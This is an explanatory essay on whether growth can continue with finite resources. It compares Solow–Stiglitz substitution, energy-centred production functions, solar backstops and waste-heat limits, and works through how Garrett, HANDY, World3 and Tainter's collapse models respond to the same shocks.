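Production can continue without a resource if the elasticity of substitution between capital and that resource is above one. Below one, output per unit of resource has a ceiling however much capital people build, so a finite stock can produce only a finite total output. With an elasticity of 0.5, a stock worth 100 years of current use could never yield more than 2,000 years' worth of today's output. With an elasticity of 0.25, the limit is about 270 years' worth.

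The first three rows barely differ when resource use halves, so we can learn little from modest cuts about what happens when the resource is nearly gone. Stiglitz himself makes this point, and he suspects that the statistical errors are large enough for optimists and pessimists to keep arguing. Groth reports that estimates for capital and energy are inconclusive.

### How much technical progress is enough?

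Even with poor substitution, people can keep output steady if they get more from each unit of the resource. A stock that would last 100 years at the current rate of use will last for ever if people instead use 1% of what remains each year. Use then falls by 1% a year, so efficiency has to rise by at least 1% a year to make up for it.

With an elasticity of one, Stiglitz also allowed the population to grow at a rate $n$. If technical progress raises the output from given inputs by $\tau$ a year and people extract a fraction $u$ of the remaining stock, consumption per person grows in the long run at

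$$g = \frac{\tau-\gamma n-\gamma u}{1-\alpha}.$$

People can always extract the resource more slowly, so consumption per person can grow whenever the rate of technical progress $\tau$ exceeds $\gamma n$, the resource share times the population growth rate. With a resource share of 0.05 and 1% population growth, progress of just over 0.05% a year is enough. If progress is 1% a year and people extract 2% of the stock each year, consumption per person grows by 1.2% a year.

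This formula takes progress as given. Groth examines a model in which people pay for research out of output, so research needs the resource too. Lasting growth then requires either a growing population, which supplies more ideas, or implausibly strong returns to capital. If population is constant and people extract 1% of the stock each year, consumption per person falls by 0.2% a year, which halves it in almost 350 years. This calculation gives capital and knowledge together a weight of 0.75, which Groth considers realistic, and the resource a weight of 0.05.

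Physics also limits how efficiently a particular fuel can be used. According to figures from Dasgupta that Groth cites, generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity took nearly seven pounds of coal in 1900 and less than one by the 1960s, an improvement of about 3% a year. But a pound of good coal contains only about 3.7 kilowatt-hours of heat. At that pace, power stations would have had to turn all of the coal's heat into electricity after roughly another 40 years, which is impossible.

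Dasgupta and Heal instead modelled progress as the discovery, at an unknown date, of a technology that makes the old resource unnecessary. Economists call this a backstop technology. It removes the need for endless improvements in efficiency, provided that it arrives before the old resource becomes too scarce to support the search for it.

### The "conjuring trick"

Georgescu-Roegen calls Solow's result a "conjuring trick". He argues that capital and labour turn materials into products, and that adding more of them can only reduce waste. Better machines can help a bakery spill less flour, but it still needs flour to make bread. Herman Daly, an economist known for advocating a steady-state economy, also holds that physical laws make natural resources essential.

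Georgescu-Roegen's objection that building ever more capital would itself exhaust the resource is mistaken, because Solow's model already includes this use. New machines are part of output, and $R$ covers everything needed to make them. The problem is that, in the model, the resource needed per machine also shrinks towards zero. In the 12-year example, capital after a century is 2.7 times its starting level and resource use is 1/360 of its starting level, so each tonne of material or barrel of oil supports 360 times as much output as before.

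Groth argues in defence that "capital" and "consumption" should mean goods of rising quality and falling material content, including services. This makes large improvements easier to imagine, but it doesn't make unlimited improvement plausible, because even a service like a haircut requires a heated room and food for the barber. Groth accepts that these models are tools for thought experiments, and that an economy with ever more capital per unit of resource might enter a phase in which substitution works quite differently.

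Stiglitz largely avoids this dispute by setting aside very long-run problems, including those that thermodynamics raises. Georgescu-Roegen answers that the survival of the species is a long-run problem. They are therefore partly answering different questions, Stiglitz about the next century or so and Georgescu-Roegen about the whole future.

### Does energy matter more than it costs?

These results depend heavily on the resource share of 0.05. Economists justify it by arguing that a firm buys energy until the last unit earns only what it costs. If energy is 5% of costs, using 1% less should therefore lower output by about 0.05%. Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr objected that this cost share understates energy's role. They measured the useful work that an economy gets from its fuel, food and electricity, and argued that growth in this work accounts for much of the economic growth that economists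 had credited to unexplained technical progress.

If energy's true weight were 0.5 and capital's were still 0.30, Solow's condition would fail. In the example using Stiglitz's formula, growth of 1.2% a year would become a decline of 0.7% a year, although slower extraction could still restore growth.

Keen, Ayres and Standish (2019), in *A Note on the Role of Energy in Production*, go further and stop treating energy as a separate input. Keen (2019), in *Labour without energy is a corpse; capital without energy is a sculpture*, gives the reasoning in the title. Neither workers nor machines can do anything without energy, so energy belongs inside both terms. As Hanley writes the function, it is

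$$Q = (K E_K)^{\alpha}(L E_L)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

where $E_K$ and $E_L$ are the energy used per unit of capital and labour. Hanley notes that its units are wrong, because the result comes out in dollars multiplied by joules. Keen calculates that it takes an 80% cut in energy to lower output by 10% in the standard function, but only a 15% cut in this one.

The difference depends heavily on the exponent of two-thirds. Keen and his co-authors argue that it should come from comparisons between countries instead of from capital's share of income. With the conventional one-third, a 10% fall in output would take a 27% cut in energy. The function also rules out substitution by construction. $K E_K$ is the total energy that machines use, so adding machines without adding energy does not raise output. But some capital can replace energy, such as insulation, which needs none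 and lets a household burn less fuel for the same warmth.

Keen (2023), in *Putting Energy Back into Economics*, gives a more direct estimate, in which a 1% change in world energy use goes with a 0.97% change in output. Two studies that he criticises give energy an exponent of 0.03 or 0.04. But Keen's regression appears to have energy and output swapped. His line for total amounts, $y = 0.137x + 3{,}510$, makes sense only if $x$ is output and $y$ is energy. World output of 80,000 billion dollars then gives about 14,500 million tonnes of oil equivalent, close to actual use. If $x$ were energy, 14,000 million tonnes would produce only 5,400 billion dollars of output.

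With the variables in the right order, his data imply that a 1% change in energy goes with a change of about 0.7% in output. This is still far above 0.04, but it doesn't measure the effect of a fuel shortage, because recessions also reduce demand for fuel.

Germany, which lost most of its Russian gas, provides a rough test. Its primary energy use fell by about 13% between 2021 and 2023. An exponent of two-thirds implies a 9% fall in output, but real GDP in 2023 was slightly above its 2021 level. Some factories closed, and Germany could import some energy-intensive goods, which the whole world cannot do. Even so, the case is evidence against a fixed relationship between energy use and output over a few years, though it is much weaker evidence about the effects of a 50% or 90% cut.

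### Solar power as a backstop

In 1979 Stiglitz reported an "informed consensus" that practically boundless energy, such as solar, would become available at reasonable cost within a century. Solar power now fits that description much better than it did then. Between 2010 and 2024 the prices of solar panels and of lithium-ion batteries each fell by roughly 90%. The world installed about 600 billion watts of panels in 2024, bringing the total to more than 2 trillion. Panels produce nothing at night and less under cloud, so average output was about a quarter of a trillion watts, or 7% of the world's electricity.

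A cheap energy source helps only if it yields much more energy than people use to build and run it. At an energy return of 20 to 1, 5% of the energy produced is used to supply more energy. At 5 to 1 the share is 20%, and at 2 to 1 it is 50%. Published estimates for solar vary widely, mainly because researchers disagree about what to count. A panel that lasts 30 years and takes 1.5 years to generate the energy used to make it has a return of 20 to 1. If storage increases the energy used by 50% and loses 10% of the output, the return falls to 12 to 1.

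Rapid growth temporarily uses up much of this surplus, because making panels takes energy before they produce any. If the stock of panels grows by 25% a year and each takes 1.5 years to generate the energy used to make it, making the additional panels uses about 37% of what the existing ones produce. Once the stock stops growing, replacing old panels takes only 5%.

Unlike pumping oil, using sunlight today does not reduce tomorrow's supply, although the best solar sites may fill up first. Georgescu-Roegen accepted that people cannot control how much sunlight reaches the Earth, and concluded that the resource problem is essentially about minerals.

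### Wear and materials

Solar panels also decay. Suppose the world ran on 10 trillion watts of solar power. That is about half its present energy use, but it would be enough because electric motors and heat pumps waste less than engines and boilers. At recent average output, this would take about 75 trillion watts of panel capacity. If panels last 30 years, about 2.5 trillion watts of capacity would need replacing every year, four times what the world installed in 2024.

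Recycling can supply much of the material, but not while the stock is growing. If use of a metal rises by 2% a year and products last 30 years, today's scrap comes from products made when use was 55% of its present level. Mines have to supply the rest, even if no metal is lost. After growth stops, a 95% recovery rate means replacing 5% of the stock every 30 years. Ore equal to the amount already in use would then last 600 years.

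Substitution eases some shortages, since aluminium can replace copper in many cables and sodium can replace lithium in some batteries. Cheap energy also makes poorer ores worth mining. But as the grade of copper ore falls from 0.6% to 0.1%, the rock miners must move for each tonne of metal rises from about 170 tonnes to 1,000, and the waste increases too. Georgescu-Roegen suspected that scarcity of matter might prove more critical than scarcity of energy.

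### How long could energy use keep growing?

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. World energy use is about 20 trillion watts, compared with roughly 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight that the Earth absorbs. If energy use grows by 2% a year from a source that adds heat, such as nuclear fusion, the time until it reaches a power $P$ is

$$t = \frac{\ln(P/20)}{\ln 1.02}.$$

The Earth sheds heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, which gives the approximate direct warming.

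| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use, trillion watts | Years from now | Direct warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (today) | 20 | 0 | 0.01°C |
| 1% | 1,200 | 207 | 0.7°C |
| 10% | 12,000 | 323 | 7°C |
| 100% | 120,000 | 439 | 54°C |

Waste heat would therefore become a serious problem in about two centuries. Once it reached 1% of absorbed sunlight, extra water vapour and other feedbacks would probably at least double the direct warming. Halving the growth rate to 1% a year would only double the time, to a little over 400 years.

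Solar panels on the ground mostly avoid this problem, because the land beneath them would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway, but they are limited by space. Panels that convert 20% of the light falling on 1% of the world's land would produce about 54 trillion watts. Energy use growing at 2% a year would reach that level in 50 years. Covering all the land would allow growth to continue for about 280 years.

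If energy use levelled off, output per unit of energy would have to rise 52-fold for GDP to grow 2% a year for two centuries. It rose about 1.6-fold in the half-century after 1970.

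## How would each model respond to the same change?

In Garrett's model, output cannot keep growing while energy use stays flat. World3 allows this only through one-off improvements, and HANDY and Tainter's theory have no term for it. The models share so few variables that the clearest way to compare them is to make the same change in each and follow the equations. Tainter's theory has no equations of its own, so this section uses the kingdom with its layers of administration and two formal versions of his argument.

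### If discovery of new energy stops

Garrett's equation for the growth rate of wealth, $\eta$, includes the percentage change in energy reserves. Without discoveries, reserves shrink each year by the amount people use. Suppose wealth is growing at 2% a year, reserves equal 100 years of current use, and decay and the energy needed for materials stay the same. The growth rate then falls to about 0.14% after a century and never goes below zero.

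However, energy use falls because shrinking reserves also reduce it directly. It peaks after 12 years at 5% above its starting level and is about 60% below that level after a century. If wealth is proportional to energy use, it falls by the same percentage. In *Modes of growth in dynamic systems*, Garrett shows that the flow from a closed reserve peaks when the system has absorbed a quarter of the total, then declines without any outside shock.

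The version of HANDY by Badoual and colleagues has no discovery term, so its non-renewable stock can only shrink. Once that stock has gone, the population survives only if people can extract what they consume from renewable nature alone. If each person can extract at most 1 unit, the population settles at 0.4 when each consumes 0.6 and dies out when each consumes 1.5. It also dies out at 1.05, but more slowly, shrinking by only about a tenth per unit of time after the non-renewable stock has gone.

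World3 has no discovery term either, because its resource stock includes undiscovered deposits. The only way to represent a failure of discovery is to make the stock smaller. Suppose 60 of the original 100 units remain, and half of those turn out not to exist. That leaves 30 units out of 70, or 43%. Extraction then takes 17% of industrial capital instead of 5%, which slows the growth of capital from 3.9% to 2.5% a year. Growth stops after industry has used another 6 units, instead of 26. Population keeps growing for a while after that.

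In Tainter's theory, new energy supports new complexity. Without new energy, each added layer uses up some of the existing surplus. The kingdom with four layers has a surplus of 42 units of grain. Solving three more problems, each with another layer, reduces the surplus to 10 units, and solving a fourth the same way turns it into a deficit of 21. The theory does not specify how often problems arise, so it cannot be used to predict when this would happen.

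The network simulation of Tainter's argument has no energy reserve, but one can lower its harvests permanently. Administrators can raise output by at most 23%, so if harvests fall by more than 19%, even the best-organised society is short of energy every year. It then keeps appointing administrators until no labourers are left.

### If decay doubles

| Model | What doubles | Before | After | Sign changes? |
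|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrett, low decay | Decay parameter, 0.3 to 0.6 | Wealth grows 2% a year | Grows 1.1% | No |
| Garrett, high decay | Decay parameter, 0.6 to 1.2 | Wealth grows 2% a year | Shrinks 1% | Yes |
| World3, cheap resources | Yearly wear, 1/14 to 1/7 of capital | Capital grows 3.9% a year | Shrinks 3.2% | Yes |
| Tainter's theory, four layers | Upkeep per layer, 12 to 24 | Surplus of 42 | Loss of 6 | Yes |
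| HANDY with non-renewables | No such term | – | – | Cannot answer |

In Garrett's model, growth is proportional to $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the decay parameter, so doubling $\delta$ reverses growth only if $\delta$ was above 0.5. If $\delta$ was lower, the slowdown is temporary, because the long-run growth rate is half the rate of technological change, whatever the level of decay. With technological change at 4% a year, growth in the first row would recover to 1.8% within 50 years.

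That result assumes that losses are a fixed share of intake. The predator-prey equations in *Modes of growth in dynamic systems* make losses a share of the system's size instead:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \gamma N^{1/3}R - \delta N, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \beta R - \gamma N^{1/3}R.$$

Here $\delta$ is a yearly loss rate and $\beta$ is the rate at which the reserve replenishes itself. The equilibrium size is $(\beta/\gamma)^3$, which does not depend on $\delta$. If the loss rate doubles from 3% to 6% a year, a system in equilibrium at first shrinks by 3% a year. A smaller system takes less from the reserve, so the reserve builds up until the system returns to its old size, with twice the reserve and twice the flow. Garrett applies these equations, which require a reserve that replenishes itself, to fish stocks rather than economies.

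HANDY has no term for wear, so its reserves fall only when people consume them. If a term is added so that a fraction $\nu$ of the reserves rots or rusts per unit of time, the loss works like extra consumption, and the formula for the lasting population still applies. In Badoual and colleagues' standard settings, each person holds about 0.55 units of reserves at equilibrium. For the society that consumes 0.6 and extracts at a rate of 1, raising $\nu$ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the lasting population from 0.29 to 0.18, and raising it to 0.8 leaves no lasting population.

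Doubling the model's death coefficient makes the population shrink at first. But if consumption per person is constant, the equilibrium population stays the same, because it depends only on consumption, extraction and nature's capacity. Each person ends up with larger reserves, which brings deaths and births back into balance.

Meadows, Randers and Meadows list depreciation among the basic flows in World3. If it doubles, industry immediately has to reinvest 45% of its output, instead of the 35% assumed here, to keep its capital constant. People could make up the difference by cutting consumption from 43% to 33% of industrial output. If they don't, industry shrinks even though resources are plentiful.

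Tainter gives no rate of decay, so the nearest equivalent is higher upkeep. The kingdom could respond by dropping one layer, which would turn the loss of 6 into a surplus of 3. In the model by Bardi and colleagues, doubling both decay constants hardly changes early growth, because losses are proportional to accumulated pollution, which starts at a thousandth of the resources.

### If people cut resource use after decline has begun

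In Garrett's model, energy use follows from the size of civilisation and its reserves, so a deliberate cut has to come from outside the equations. If people halve their energy use and the ratio of energy to wealth stays constant, wealth halves too. But the result is different in the physical part of the model if materials also take half as much energy to obtain, because civilisation then takes in as much material as before.

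If the energy needed per unit of material doesn't change, intake halves, and the outcome depends on how one models decay. Take a civilisation that loses 3% of its material a year and takes in 2.7%, so that it shrinks by 0.3% a year. Halving intake alone doesn't reverse the decline, but it changes the rate. If losses are a fixed multiple of intake, the decline slows to 0.15% a year. If losses are a fixed share of the existing material, it speeds up to 1.65%.

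HANDY can recover if extraction returns in time to the workable range, above what each person consumes but below that amount plus nature's capacity.

Badoual and colleagues' formula also implies that a society could recover despite permanent damage to nature. Suppose damage lowers nature's capacity from 1 to 0.8, and each person consumes 1 unit. The old extraction rate of 1.9 then exceeds the limit of 1.8, and the society dies out. Cutting extraction to 1.4 would allow a lasting population of 0.16, compared with 0.24 in undamaged nature, if the cut came early enough for the population to reach that level. Badoual and colleagues add that a society that recovers without non-renewable resources may be very different from the one before, and probably could not run computer simulations like theirs.

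In HANDY, elites can cause a collapse in which commoners starve while nature is abundant. Using less of nature does not help the commoners in that case.

In World3, cutting resource use does not free any capital already used in mining. Suppose 30% of the original resource stock is left and industry uses 1% of the original stock each year. Halving that rate would delay the fall to 20% by ten years, but capital would keep shrinking by at least 1.3% a year. To stop it shrinking, people would have to reinvest about 43% of output.

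A decline caused by pollution also continues for a time after a cut, because the harm from pollution is delayed. Once emissions are low enough, natural processes can gradually remove the pollution, but nothing in the model replaces used resources.

In Tainter's model, cutting complexity helps because it moves the kingdom back along its benefit curve. This reversal isn't possible in Bardi and colleagues' equations. At time 18 in their published run, the economy is shrinking by about 11% per unit of time. Halving the bureaucracy at that point would slow the decline to about 5–6%, but growth would not return because less than 1% of the resources remain. Using those resources more slowly would make them last longer but would not rebuild the economy.

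### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Some of these differences are only a matter of scale. The energy needed to obtain materials in Garrett's model and the extraction share in World3 both rise when miners have used up the best deposits. Garrett uses one number for the whole of civilisation, while World3 assigns the increase to a particular part of industry. Bardi and colleagues note that Tainter, in later work, also connected mineral depletion with falling energy returns, so mining can be one case of declining returns among many.

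HANDY and World3 can also be combined. *Interdependence of Growth, Structure, Size and Resource Consumption* (2021) keeps HANDY's equation for nature but has machines, rather than workers, extract the resources. Investment adds machines and depreciation wears them out, much as in World3. Doubling depreciation in this merged model would therefore damage industry and leave fewer machines for extraction, which would slow the depletion of nature.

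*Global history, the emergence of chaos and inducing sustainability in networks* connects population models with Tainter's reasoning about costs. In its model of population, resources and wealth, sustainable societies settle where the marginal benefit of growth equals the marginal cost, while unsustainable ones reach the point where total benefit equals total cost. The kingdom would stop at four layers under the first rule and somewhere between seven and eight under the second.

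The models also describe different places and periods. According to *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability*, HANDY applies to societies between the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, although Badoual and colleagues use their version to think about the present. If a province's institutions failed and its people moved elsewhere, Tainter's theory could count that as a collapse. The same event might not appear in Garrett's model or World3, which contain only world totals.

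Other disagreements remain even when the models are applied at the same scale. HANDY and World3 both allow a society to stop growing and still produce goods year after year. In Garrett's model, however, constant energy use means zero real production, so the stabilised world that the Club of Rome team recommended would have no real output if its energy use stayed flat.

Tainter and Bardi disagree about what makes returns fall, and they interpret the loss of silver from Roman coins differently. Tainter takes it as a sign that government had become too expensive. Bardi and colleagues point out that his 1988 book never mentions the depletion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain, which could have had the same effect. They cite evidence that Roman metal production collapsed during the third-century crisis, but accept that this does not prove the mines were running out. Records of silver output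 per miner before the crisis would help to distinguish the two explanations. If output per miner held steady while the army and court cost more and more, that would fit Tainter's explanation better.

| | Garrett | HANDY with non-renewables | World3 | Tainter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the decline | Losses exceed intake, or reserves shrink faster than civilisation's growth can offset | People consume more than they can extract, or extract more than nature can replace | Extraction or pollution leaves too little output for investment | New complexity costs more than it brings in |
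| From within or outside | Outside for losses above intake; within for shrinking reserves | Within | Within | Weakness from within, often with a final push from outside |
| Speed | Gradual with shrinking reserves; can accelerate if losses exceed intake | Abrupt or very slow, in arbitrary time units | Capital shrinks by roughly 1–4% a year; population follows later | A few decades at most, by definition; the theory gives no rate |
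| Can it be undone? | Yes, if new energy or lower losses lift intake above losses | Yes, if extraction and consumption return to the workable range in time | Partly: investment can rebuild capital, but used resources do not return | Yes, by simplifying; not in Bardi's version once resources have gone |
| What would count against it | A decade of flat world energy use with normal real output | A society that lasts for centuries on renewables while extracting outside the workable range | Most resources used up while extraction still takes a small share of capital | A collapse in which new institutions were still bringing in more than they cost |
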